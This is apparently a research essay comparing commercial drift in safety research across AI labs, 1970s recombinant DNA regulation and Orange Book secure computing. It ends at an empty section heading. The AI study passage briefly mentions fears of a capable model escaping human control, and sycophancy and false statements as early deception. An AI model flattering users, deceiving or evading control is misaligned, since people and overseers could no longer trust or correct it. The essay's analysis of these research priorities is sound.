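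A company with fewer products has fewer uses for an unexpected discovery. When AT&T founded Bell Labs in 1925, nobody knew which sciences would matter for electrical communication, so the company paid for work in many and assumed that some part of its business would eventually benefit. A company with a narrower business can't assume this. Universities sometimes develop the ideas such a company drops. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation*, recounts that IBM conceived a simpler design for computer processors in 1975 and set it aside because the business had no use for it. Researchers at Berkeley heard of the idea five years later and developed it with government money. Processors of this type now run nearly every smartphone.

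### Machine-learning laboratories open and close

In the 2010s technology companies went back to publishing research, this time in machine learning. Most of the researchers they wanted worked at universities. Albergotti reports that companies attracted them with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. The promise probably saved the companies money, since biology firms that allowed less scientific freedom had to pay researchers more.

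The researchers then published papers that helped the universities they had left. In 2017 a team at Google described the transformer, the design that today's language models rely on, and OpenAI used it to build its GPT models. By 2022 DeepMind alone produced 12 percent of the world's most-cited AI papers, according to Sifted.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In February 2023, Google told its AI researchers to hold off sharing their work, according to a Washington Post report quoted on Slashdot (2023). The Post reported that these researchers had published nearly 500 studies since 2019, and that Google would now share papers only after it had turned the work into products.

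DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, later tightened its own publication rules. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that papers now faced stricter vetting. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) repeats the scientists' claim that the company wanted to protect its lead. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that strategically sensitive papers on generative AI also had to wait six months before publication. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and had updated its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to research outside the company.

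Meta kept its research open for longer. Its Fundamental AI Research laboratory, FAIR, had worked much like a university department under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. In 2025 Meta began requiring FAIR's work to pass a stricter internal review before release, according to six people cited in The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*. Sherwood News reported that Meta was also pressing FAIR over the direction of its work. In October Meta cut about 600 AI jobs, some of them at FAIR, according to PYMNTS's *LeCun’s Exit Deals a Blow to Meta’s AI Ambitions Amid Cost Pressures*. In November LeCun told colleagues he would leave to start a company, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025).

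LeCun's departure is weak evidence of commercial pressure by itself, because he also disagreed with Meta about the science and thinks language models are the wrong approach. Meta has not simply closed its research, either. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the family of models Meta had just launched as open source.

DeepMind's work has changed as well as its publication rules. Nolan's interviews suggest that the laboratory is now organised more tightly around improving and selling Gemini, Google's main AI model. A former engineer recalled that people who joined before 2023 expected a research laboratory, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". DeepMind has also reassigned most of AlphaFold 2's authors, some to Gemini but others to genomics, enzyme design and nuclear fusion. Over the past year it gained expertise in robotics and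 in machine learning for science but lost expertise in language models, which suggests that it has not given up science to work on Gemini.

Researchers have been leaving too. Zeki Data, a company that tracks 20,900 technical staff at ten AI companies, estimates that DeepMind hired about 12 people for every one who left in the spring of 2023, but only about two for every one by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, links this to the stricter publication rules. The rules may have contributed, but 25 percent of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI, none of which is an obvious choice for someone who wants to publish freely. Current and former staff told Nolan that people had also left because of cash offers, low morale and the prospect of valuable shares in OpenAI and Anthropic.

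Many other researchers had already left universities. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, cite an estimate that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry. Those who stay may lack the computing power to study large models. Daniel Zhang, a policy manager at Stanford University, told Albergotti in 2024 that researchers often complained of having too little of it for their doctoral theses. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, has been urging academics to stay out of large technology companies and publish openly (The Information, 2026).

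### Why both periods of openness ended

AT&T shared Unix because the law prevented it from selling the system, and it stopped when the law changed. Machine-learning companies were always free to sell their research, but they shared it because they needed to recruit academics and had few products that a rival could copy from a paper. Like AT&T, Google shared less once it could capture more of the profit from its research, in its case because customers wanted language models.

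Having a product can change a company's decision about whether to publish its research. Suppose that publishing a new training method would help a company recruit, and that this is worth $2 million. Before the company has a product, it loses nothing when rivals read the paper, so it publishes. If it later sells $500 million worth of AI services a year and expects publishing to cost it 2 percent of that, or $10 million, it keeps the method secret. But if rivals are likely to discover the method themselves within six months, waiting that long might reduce the loss to $1 million. The company would then gain by publishing late, so an embargo like DeepMind's makes sense.

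Patents could in theory let a company publish and still get paid, as they often do in medicine. But Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, told Science magazine that AI companies have learned they gain little from disclosing their advances, in a report that appears in Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations*. Google patented aspects of the transformer, but Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, doubts that anyone pays for it. A patent on a training method is also hard to enforce, because a company may not know which methods its rivals use.

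Outsiders also recovered more easily from the closure of Unix, because Berkeley's programmers already had the source code and could replace it a piece at a time on ordinary university computers. Today's closest equivalent is a model whose developer releases its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds. Leading Chinese companies have often done this, and in July 2026 Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models at the time. Researchers can run and change such a model, but the weights alone do not reveal its training data or methods, and few universities could afford to repeat the training.

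### What counts of papers and disclosures show

Several groups have tried to measure how much AI companies disclose. In July 2026 the metascientist John Ioannidis and two colleagues posted a preprint on all 317 AI companies that had been privately owned and worth more than $1 billion at some time since 1998. They counted papers and preprints whose first or last author worked for one of these companies, on the assumption that those authors had led the research. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* gives the main results:

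- **No papers at all:** 166 of the 317 companies, or 52.4 percent, had never led one.
- **Share of the field:** the companies led 950 of the 919,486 AI papers published in 2025, about one in a thousand.
- **Concentration:** 16 companies received 92 percent of the citations, and OpenAI alone received 39 percent.
- **Value:** a company's valuation had practically no relationship to the number of papers it had led.

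These figures provide little evidence about drift because they mostly measure how much the companies had published, not whether their publishing had declined. Many companies worth $1 billion build products on other people's models and may never have done publishable research. The sample also excludes Google, Meta and Microsoft, which are publicly traded and whose laboratories did much of the publishing in the 2010s.

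The count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where many companies now announce their results. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, calls this the "blogification" of research. He thinks what matters is whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check and build on its work. By that standard, a blog post with working code is more open than a journal article without any, though a company can use a blog to advertise a result that nobody can check.

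Two studies of AI conferences do cover changes over time. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to analyze 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of experimental papers with at least one author from industry peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell noticeably. Gnewuch and Ruas searched about 49,800 papers from ten conferences for acknowledgements of company funding. The share of papers with such acknowledgements rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then slipped to 9 percent in 2022. These figures are a lower limit, since not every paper names its funders.

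Both declines seem to have begun before ChatGPT, so the restrictions that followed it cannot have started them. Growth in university research may explain part of the change. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies published fewer papers, but they measured companies' share of papers. The five conferences published ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014, so companies could have published more papers each year and still lost share.

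Company papers have also become better documented. Coakley and colleagues used language models to check whether each paper provided seven things that help others repeat the work, such as code, open data and a description of the hardware. Academic papers usually did better until 2017, and company papers usually did better from 2018. Over the whole period, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The share of all papers in the field that offered code and used open data rose from 11 percent to 64 percent. The models checked only whether a paper mentioned a link to its code, so some of that code may be incomplete or may not run.

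Coakley and colleagues suspect that the papers companies still publish mostly describe work with little commercial value and are written by people who follow academic habits. Published papers can therefore improve while companies disclose less overall. Suppose a laboratory completes ten projects, publishes all of them, and releases code for five. Later it completes another ten, publishes four, and releases code for three. The proportion of its papers with code has risen from 50 to 75 percent, but outsiders now receive code from three projects instead of five.

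The Foundation Model Transparency Index avoids this problem by scoring companies on what they disclose about their main AI models, including how they trained them and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may have come from the 2025 edition adding companies and revising its questions. IBM scored 95, so a company can evidently disclose a great deal and stay in business. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The index measures secrecy that conference papers don't reveal. Zhang, who helped establish it, said in 2024 that large technology companies still published many papers but were less likely to reveal how their most advanced models worked.

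Companies may also keep considerable influence over research even as they publish a smaller share of it. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12 percent of company-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of those with public or charitable funding and 2 percent of those with no declared funding. Company-funded papers also increasingly cited one another. The difference in citations may arise because companies funded the strongest researchers, much as productive biologists were more likely to patent. Even so, if other researchers imitate the most-cited work, company interests can affect what the field considers important.

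### Secrecy for safety and secrecy for profit

AI companies also have a reason for secrecy that AT&T did not have with Unix, since their research could help people do serious harm. David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, argues that anyone who downloads an open model can disable its safety features and misuse it. Detailed papers on training methods might also help people build dangerous models. A company that withholds such work may be acting responsibly, even if the secrecy also benefits its shareholders.

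OpenAI cited both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of models like GPT-4 when it withheld the model's size, training data and methods from its 2023 technical report. Anthropic told Albergotti in 2024 that it would publish all its safety research but held back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. The two motives are especially hard to separate at a company like Anthropic, which sees competition between developers as dangerous. If it believes faster rivals make AI less safe, keeping a capability finding from them helps both its sales and, in its view, safety.

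Google's conduct around the release of ChatGPT helps to distinguish fear of misuse from competition as a motive. Four weeks before the release, the Google research executive Zoubin Ghahramani said in an interview that it would not be responsible for Google to let people generate material in bulk without controls, according to Fortune (2023). Within months of ChatGPT's success, Google had opened its own chatbot to the public and told its researchers to hold back their papers. If fear of misuse had mainly driven these decisions, we might expect Google to have become more cautious about releasing chatbots as well as papers. A company can defend treating them differently, since it can monitor a chatbot but can't recall a paper. But the timing suggests that competition had a good deal to do with both changes.

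The length of a publication delay is another clue to whether its purpose is commercial or protective. A training method may lose most of its commercial value within six months as rivals catch up, but instructions for misuse seldom become harmless that quickly. Security flaws are an exception, because a developer can use the time to fix them. A fixed embargo on all strategically sensitive papers therefore looks more commercial than protective, unless the company checks whether the danger has passed when the embargo ends.

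The most informative papers are those that only one of the two motives would give a company reason to withhold. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers told the Financial Times DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others. Publishing a poor test result gives criminals very little help but may embarrass the company, so if the account is right, the motive in those cases was probably commercial. The researchers said DeepMind had also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The motive there is less clear, because describing a weakness might help attackers, but DeepMind might also have wanted to avoid a public quarrel with a competitor.

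If a company withheld a paper as dangerous even though it would have impressed customers, that would be evidence of a safety motive. Outsiders rarely learn that such papers exist, which makes companies look more self-interested than they may be. The scientists who speak to newspapers may also be those whose papers the company refused. A fairer test would need the company's review records, including the reason for each refusal and whether the company showed the work privately to outside safety researchers. A company worried about misuse could share a dangerous finding in confidence with people who would help fix the problem. If it refused to do even that, misuse would be a less convincing explanation for withholding the paper.

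## What happened to safety research when earlier fields became industries

Scientists' choice of topics and companies' publication rules are only indirect evidence about safety research. Two older fields provide more direct evidence, because people in both were working on hazards before there was much to sell. In 1971, five years before the biotechnology company Genentech opened, biologists began arguing about the danger of moving genes between species. At about the same time, the US military began paying for research on secure computers, when no commercial machine could reliably prevent some of its users from reading secret data stored on it.

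### The experiment Janet Mertz gave up

In December 1970 Janet Mertz, a new graduate student, joined Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University. She planned to put genes from the monkey virus SV40 into the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which would copy them for study. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. It had also contaminated some early polio vaccine, and many people who received the vaccine had antibodies to it (Fredrickson, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991).

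Mertz described her plan at a summer course in June 1971. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, called Berg and urged him to stop, because bacteria carrying a tumour gene might spread from person to person. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that Mertz gave up the experiment, partly because she already had doubts about genetic engineering. Berg at first saw no real danger but suspended the work that winter.

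Mertz kept working on DNA in test tubes. In 1972 she and Ronald Davis found that an enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA so that any two cut pieces can stick together. This made it easy to produce *recombinant DNA*, which joins genes from different organisms. Mertz could then have been the first person to copy a foreign gene in bacteria. When someone at a meeting that August asked whether she had tried, she said she had sterilised her samples instead.

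Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) went ahead with bacterial genes in 1973. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, then worked with them to copy frog DNA, which he had chosen because it seemed unlikely to be dangerous. Yi argues that the pause at Berg's laboratory gave Cohen and Boyer their opportunity. Commerce had little to do with Mertz's loss, so the priority rule can penalise caution even in a field with nothing to sell.

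### A moratorium and a patent application

The new experiments alarmed many biologists. In July 1974 Berg and other scientists, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking colleagues to postpone experiments that would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics their species did not already resist, or that would put animal virus genes into bacteria.

By then Niels Reimers, who managed Stanford's patent licensing, had read a newspaper article suggesting that bacteria might one day make insulin. He persuaded a hesitant Cohen to seek a patent, and Stanford applied in November 1974, during the moratorium. Reimers told the government that Stanford would use its patent rights to help prevent misuse, but conceded that the main safeguard was scientists' restraint. Morrow and Robert Helling, who had co-written papers on which the application was based, refused to sign away their claims to be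 inventors.

In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most experiments, with precautions that depended on the estimated risk. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of human genetic engineering and biological weapons. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss who would control the technology, but decided against it. According to another historian cited by Yi, Berg feared that news of the patent would derail the safety talks. The scientists who set the field's safety agenda therefore spent little time on how commercial competition might affect it.

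The NIH adopted the agreement as interim rules and issued full guidelines in mid-1976. The guidelines applied only to research with NIH money, and ranked laboratories by how well they could contain an organism, from P1 to P4, the most secure. *Private knowledge and public policy* (1993), a draft research proposal, reports that a spokesman for the drug company Eli Lilly said the company would ignore the guidelines when it felt able to guarantee safety itself. Companies still had some reason to comply, because breaking the guidelines would make a lawsuit harder to defend after an accident.

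### The race to clone insulin

Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech in April 1976 and set out to make human insulin in bacteria. Teams at UCSF and Harvard had the same aim.

The UCSF team broke NIH rules when one of its researchers, Axel Ullrich, copied the rat insulin gene from January to March 1977 using a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. The team learned of the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the bacteria and destroyed them only later. Its published paper described a different plasmid, which the NIH had certified only three weeks before the team finished the experiment. Some people suspected that the paper misreported what the team had done. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists in the race "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

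This episode only partly supports the displacement view. One UCSF microbiologist blamed "capitalism sticking its nose into the lab", but academics had been racing for credit long before anyone sold insulin. The first team to clone the gene stood to win both money and scientific fame, so nobody can say how much of the haste came from each.

Genentech avoided the strict NIH rules on natural human DNA by using a synthetic gene. The rules were strict because a fragment of natural DNA might carry an unknown virus gene along with the one scientists wanted. A synthetic gene contains only the sequence its makers choose, and the rules did not restrict it in the same way. Boyer did not want to work in a P4 laboratory, so in February 1977 he arranged for chemists at the City of Hope hospital to build an insulin gene from scratch. Genentech's bacteria made human insulin in 1978, and Eli Lilly signed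 a contract with the company.

The rules had led a company in a hurry to use a method that removed the hazard they addressed, though we could also call this evasion. But using the method did not show how dangerous natural fragments were. A company can make its own work safer without studying the hazard, and may prefer to do so if that is quicker.

### Why the NIH relaxed its rules

The NIH began to relax the guidelines in late 1978. Participants and historians disagree about why.

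Fredrickson, who directed the NIH in the years after Asilomar, wrote in 1991 that none of the feared hazards had appeared in the 15 years since the conference. Those who share his view hold that scientists began cautiously and relaxed as evidence of lower risk came in. Yi describes one such piece of evidence, the 1977 discovery that the genes of higher organisms contain *introns*, stretches that a cell must cut out before it can use the gene. Bacteria lack the machinery to do this, so a stray human gene would probably not work in them.

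The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the interests of those involved changed more than the evidence did. Too much remained uncertain throughout the period for the science alone to settle which rules to adopt. Within a few years, she argues, the biotechnology industry helped shift the main concern from avoiding hazards to freeing research for its commercial promise.

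Wright's best evidence is a comparison with Britain. British and American officials had access to the same scientific findings, but the British committee included trade union representatives of laboratory workers. British policy differed from American policy from 1976 to 1978, which is hard to explain by the scientific findings alone. After 1978, worries about falling behind other countries outweighed the unions' reservations, and the two policies became similar again. But the new findings about introns, which both countries had, could also explain why the policies converged.

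The discovery of introns was evidence that putting random pieces of animal DNA into bacteria was safer than it had seemed. But it revealed little about the safety of using genes that scientists had prepared so that bacteria could use them. Ullrich, for example, had worked with DNA copied from the cell's edited message, which has no introns.

The safe record since then does not settle the dispute either, because a regulator who relaxes a rule for commercial reasons may still turn out to be right about the risk. Fredrickson thought it unfair to judge the Asilomar meeting by what people learned afterwards, and the same is true of the decisions of 1978. Most likely, new evidence made it reasonable to relax some rules, while commercial and national competition affected how quickly and how far officials relaxed them.

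Yi concludes that by the late 1970s, worries about safety had given way to complaints about regulation, patents and their effects on laboratory life. This is evidence that leading biologists changed what they argued about. It would be evidence of research drift only if they also studied hazards less than they otherwise would have, which Yi did not measure.

### How Cambridge kept the question open

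In Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, safety remained a public question for much longer. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) shows that Cambridge treated recombinant DNA as a matter of public health, which gave the city powers that federal funding rules did not.

In 1976 Mayor Alfred Vellucci learned from a newspaper that Harvard planned a P3 laboratory. The Cambridge city council imposed a three-month moratorium and set up a review board of residents, including physicians, clerical workers and Sheldon Krimsky, who later became a critic of commercial science. The resulting 1977 ordinance banned P4 research and made the NIH guidelines compulsory in the city. David Baltimore complained that the ordinance prevented experiments the NIH would have allowed.

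Some companies in California avoided places where they expected regulation. Cetus, for example, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in Emeryville because it expected neighbouring Berkeley to regulate. But when Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, its managers preferred Cambridge's strict rules to the uncertainty in neighbouring places. Cambridge had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, and Biogen helped to write a new one. The company accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, and agreed to sterilise its waste before it reached the sewers. It refused only to let the city reconsider its permit every year.

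Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried to open in Somerville, a neighbouring city with no rules. About 200 residents came to discuss its plans, and the city seemed ready to ban the work. The company then opened in Boston, faced more protests, and settled in Cambridge in 1982.

In June that year, a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. Biogen said the bacteria were harmless, but its president sampled water from the sewers and answered questions from city officials.

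Later, banks financing laboratories began asking for proof that the city had approved them. An industry group promoted a model ordinance much like Cambridge's, and by 2024 ninety communities around Boston had their own rules. Scheffler uses this history to question the common assumption, shared even by critics such as Wright, that light regulation helps biotechnology.

An industry can grow under local safety rules, but the evidence doesn't show that the rules caused the growth. Biogen's scientists wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, so Cambridge could demand more of companies than most cities could. California's companies also grew quickly under looser rules. Commercial interests changed the city too. Vellucci privately told the head of the Genetics Institute that he would "roast" the company in public but wanted its jobs and taxes.

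The rules also improved safety practice more than they advanced safety research. Sterilising waste protects the neighbours even if nobody studies how long the bacteria would survive in a sewer. Health monitoring could reveal harm to workers, but it would be a poor way to detect a slow effect on people outside the laboratory.

### The Orange Book and its ratings

The US military worried about safety for a different reason. By 1970 it wanted to keep secret and ordinary information on the same computer, used by people with different security clearances. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes a report in which experts warned that no existing technology could do this safely. A second report, in 1972, put the cost of not having such systems at $100 million a year.

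The 1972 report proposed that a small part of the system check every attempt to read or change information. This part had to protect itself from tampering and be simple enough for people to analyse completely. Engineers call a program that does this a *security kernel*. The Air Force started a project to build one, but some of its senior officials thought industry would solve any problem worth solving. They never fully supported the project, and it ended in 1976. The Pentagon's research agency continued to fund similar work.

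In the late 1970s the Defense Department changed its approach. Instead of paying contractors to build secure systems, it would publish standards and rate the products that companies developed for sale. The standards appeared in 1983 as the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover. The record at NIST (1985) lists a set of companion guides in other colours, including one on mathematical proof. The main ratings were:

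- **C1 and C2:** users decide who may see their files. A C2 system also keeps a record of what users do.
- **B1 to B3:** the system labels information and enforces the labels whatever users want. A program handling Top Secret data cannot copy it into a file that someone with only Secret clearance can read. The requirements become stricter from B1 to B3.
- **A1:** the system offers much the same protection as B3, but its makers must also verify the design with formal, mathematical methods.

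The department expected companies to start at C2 and move up as customers asked for more, but most stayed near the bottom. Lipner's figures show 76 completed evaluations between 1984 and 1998, with some products counted several times. Only 15 were at B2 or above, including four at A1.

### Why Digital cancelled its secure kernel

Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, came close to joining them. Lipner and his colleague Paul Karger had the idea for a security kernel that would make one of the company's VAX computers behave like several separate machines, so that one machine could handle Secret work and another Top Secret work. Customers could keep using Digital's ordinary operating systems on each. Karger and colleagues report in *A Retrospective on the VAX VMM Security Kernel* (1991) that the kernel ran well enough for its developers to do much of their own work on it. Digital cancelled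 it in 1990, before it had received its A1 rating.

Lipner attributes the cancellation to a lack of buyers. He helped conceive the kernel, so he was well placed to know, but he is not a neutral witness. IBM's experience supports his explanation, since the company built a system for the lower B2 rating and then gave it to a security consulting firm rather than keep marketing it.

Export rules probably reduced the number of buyers further, because the US government restricted foreign sales of highly secure systems. European countries were also developing their own ratings, so a company might have to go through evaluation twice. But the export restrictions applied mainly to systems with the highest ratings, so they are a poor explanation for IBM's decision.

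Delay also mattered. Lipner joined Digital in 1981, and in the years before the cancellation many users moved from large shared computers to personal computers and networks. But Digital was also slow to release a simpler product. Lipner recalls in IEEE's *Paul Karger* (2010) that when he arrived, Karger had already prototyped a version of Digital's main operating system with roughly B1 security. Digital released a special version in about 1987 and a regular product in the 1990s. Since Digital did eventually sell that system, delay alone is unlikely to have ended the kernel. The kernel needed far more work to verify, and too few customers would pay for that.

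The government could have created more demand for A1 systems. A 1987 policy required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems by 1992, and the number of C2 evaluations rose markedly, but there was no similar requirement for A1. Companies met the standard their largest customer required and mostly went no further.

### Whether the field drifted or learned

The end of Digital's kernel seems to have been only partly a case of commercial priorities displacing safety research. The company dropped safety work that would not sell, but researchers had also learned that the approach had serious problems.

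A Naval Research Laboratory experiment found that strict labels made a military message system almost unusable. Ordinary tasks often require moving information from a more secret file to a less secret one, and every exception that lets a trusted program do this weakens the protection. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, describe how a program can also leak secrets without breaking the rules on files, for example by making the computer run faster or slower in a pattern that another program can detect. Designers found it impractical to close all these hidden channels.

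Lipner thinks the Orange Book did more harm than good. He argues that it led researchers to pursue work that went nowhere and made companies write documents to satisfy evaluators rather than to guide programmers. By the late 1990s, people who searched for flaws in commercial software were finding that evaluated products resisted attack no better than unevaluated ones. That is strong evidence against the lower ratings, but weaker evidence about A1, the highest rating, because there were so few A1 systems to attack.

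The amount of work needed for proof has also changed. An early draft of the Orange Book had a class above A1 for systems with verified code, but the final version treated this as a goal for the future. Researchers later verified the seL4 kernel down to its code, which took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its Claude model had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found.

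Lower costs could make small markets worth serving. Suppose a company spends $40 million to verify a system, and each customer will pay an extra $100,000 for the verified version. The company needs 400 customers to break even. If AI cuts the cost of verification to $2 million, the company needs only 20.

Anthropic's project supports the view that commercial work can help safety research, since Anthropic paid for proofs that anyone can use. The company also had a commercial reason to show what Claude can do. The proofs cover particular properties of the libraries, such as whether certain programs can crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. They do not show that a whole computer can keep military secrets, and they would not have made Digital's labels easier to use.

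### Outside rules mattered more than who was harmed

These cases mostly contradict the support view, which predicts that companies will pay more attention to harm to their customers than to harm to outsiders. The military was both a customer for secure computers and the main victim of leaks, but it bought few of the most secure ones. In Cambridge, Biogen agreed to inspections and sterilised its waste, even though the people at risk included neighbours who bought nothing from the company.

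Much of the difference came from whether safety was required. Cambridge could refuse a permit, while the Defense Department rated A1 systems highly but did not make its agencies buy them. When the department did set a requirement, at the C2 level, companies met it. The demand for safety also came from different groups. In biology, scientists gave the first warnings, and residents kept up the pressure after most scientists had lost interest. In computing, the demand came mainly from government security specialists, and other officials and commercial customers often didn't share it.

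Cost may explain the rest. Sterilising waste cost little compared with building a new factory, but verifying a kernel took years. We cannot separate the effects of compulsion and cost, because the cheaper measures were also the compulsory ones. A better test would be an expensive safety measure that a government made compulsory, or a cheap one that it left voluntary.

Both cases are also American and well known for their conflicts, and historians may have overlooked fields where companies quietly paid for good research on hazards. The histories of both fields record rules, products and arguments, but not how many people studied hazards each year, so we can't tell from them whether safety research shrank, or whether there would have been more of it without the companies.

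## Has drift begun in AI companies' safety research?

Histories of biotechnology and secure computing don't record how many people studied hazards each year. For AI, researchers have at least counted papers, and journalists have closely followed the companies' safety teams. The paper counts reflect better on the companies than the news coverage does, but neither shows how much safety research the companies do internally.

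### What companies study before and after release

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared the publications of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with those of six American universities. It distinguished *pre-deployment research*, the study of an AI model before release, from *post-deployment research*, the study of its effects once people use it.

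Strauss and colleagues started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Most came from searching a public database for terms such as "language model" and "GPT", and others came from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. Filtering for words such as "safety", "bias" and "testing" cut the sample roughly in half. The researchers then used an OpenAI model to classify the remaining papers by title and abstract. It labeled 1,178 as research on safety and reliability, a broad label that includes privacy, fairness and performance tests, and assigned each of these to one of eight categories. The researchers divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

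Most of the companies' safety papers were about alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend) or testing and evaluation. Both areas grew quickly. Company research on ethics and bias dwindled, which left the subject almost entirely to universities. Companies never published much about the effects of products already in use. Only four papers in the sample examined moderation and filtering, which companies rely on to stop harmful output from reaching users. Strauss and colleagues say this emphasis broadly matches what *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI.

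The study also searched all the papers for words related to high-risk uses and effects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. About 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of academic papers matched. None dealt with addiction to chatbots or people's relationships with them, although Character.ai was already facing lawsuits alleging that its bots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

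The gap between 4 and 6 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 18 percent of the matching finance papers and 26 percent of the medical ones counted as safety research. Researchers at a university with a medical school will naturally write more papers that mention hospitals, so the comparison partly measures where people apply language models.

Safety and reliability also made up a larger share of the companies' papers, 16 percent compared with 12 percent at the universities, though Strauss and colleagues mention this only in a footnote. The support view predicts this difference, but the companies also devoted a smaller share of their papers to high-risk uses, as the displacement view predicts.

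Secrecy may explain part of the companies' lead. Suppose a company completes 100 projects, 10 of them on safety. If it publishes them all, safety makes up 10 percent of its papers. If it instead keeps 60 of the other projects secret, it publishes 40 papers and safety's share rises to 25 percent, although its researchers have done the same work. Anthropic's policy of publishing safety research but holding back findings about capabilities would have this effect.

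The automated labels add more uncertainty. Strauss and colleagues name three different OpenAI models in different places as the one that sorted the papers, so their work would be hard to repeat exactly. Each paper could go into only one category, and several papers on sycophancy (a model's habit of flattering its users) ended up under alignment rather than post-deployment risks. The two kinds of research also overlap. When Strauss and colleagues checked the papers on testing and evaluation, they estimated that 15 to 35 percent dealt substantially with models in use, with little difference between companies and universities.

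### Commercial caution or concern about future systems

Strauss and colleagues offer two explanations for the pattern, both stated in the abstract of the journal version (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026). The first is commercial caution. A company that studies how its chatbot affects lonely teenagers may produce evidence for a lawsuit, and it can refuse to share the conversation records that outsiders would need to do the study themselves. The second is concern about future systems. Many people went into AI safety because they feared that a very capable model might escape human control. They see the model as the source of danger, so they study it and may regard bad medical advice from today's chatbots as a lesser problem.

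The concentration on alignment is drift only if commercial caution caused it. If researchers concentrate on alignment because they have always thought it the most important problem, money hasn't changed their priorities, even if they are wrong about its importance.

The keyword counts help a little to distinguish commercial interest from concern about future systems. Companies wrote about 30 percent of the papers in the sample. They wrote 24 of the 52 on hallucinations, coding errors and similar mistakes, nearly half, but only 8 of the 61 on misinformation. Coding errors harm customers, while misinformation mostly harms outsiders, so commercial interest explains this difference well. Concern about future systems explains it less well, since researchers with that concern should neglect both subjects. These are small numbers, though, and an alignment researcher might study false statements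 as an early form of deception.

The history of OpenAI fits the other explanation better. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) counted words in the company's web articles and research publications over time. Safety and risk dominated both, and ethics was marginal throughout. If OpenAI wrote little about ethics before it had much to sell, sales cannot be why it does so now. But Strauss and colleagues say OpenAI's early work included studies of deployed models and its focus later shifted. A count of general words like "ethics" might miss that shift.

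Bias is a difficult case for both explanations. An employer that uses AI to screen job applicants can face a discrimination lawsuit, so a company that sells AI to employers has a commercial reason to study bias. The company may do that work privately or leave the problem to the employer.

The two causes can also work together through industrial selection. A researcher may sincerely worry about future systems, and a company may hire her because alignment methods also make its products more useful. An equally sincere colleague who studies how chatbots affect teenagers would have more trouble getting funding.

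One recent change of direction may be ordinary progress rather than drift. In December 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, announced that it was moving away from trying to fully reverse-engineer them and would focus on methods that help with practical tasks, measuring progress by how well the methods perform on those tasks. The team gave scientific reasons, including the field's mixed record and new opportunities from more capable models. The change also suits a company with products to improve, but nothing in the announcement shows that this was the motive.

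### Newer counts of safety papers

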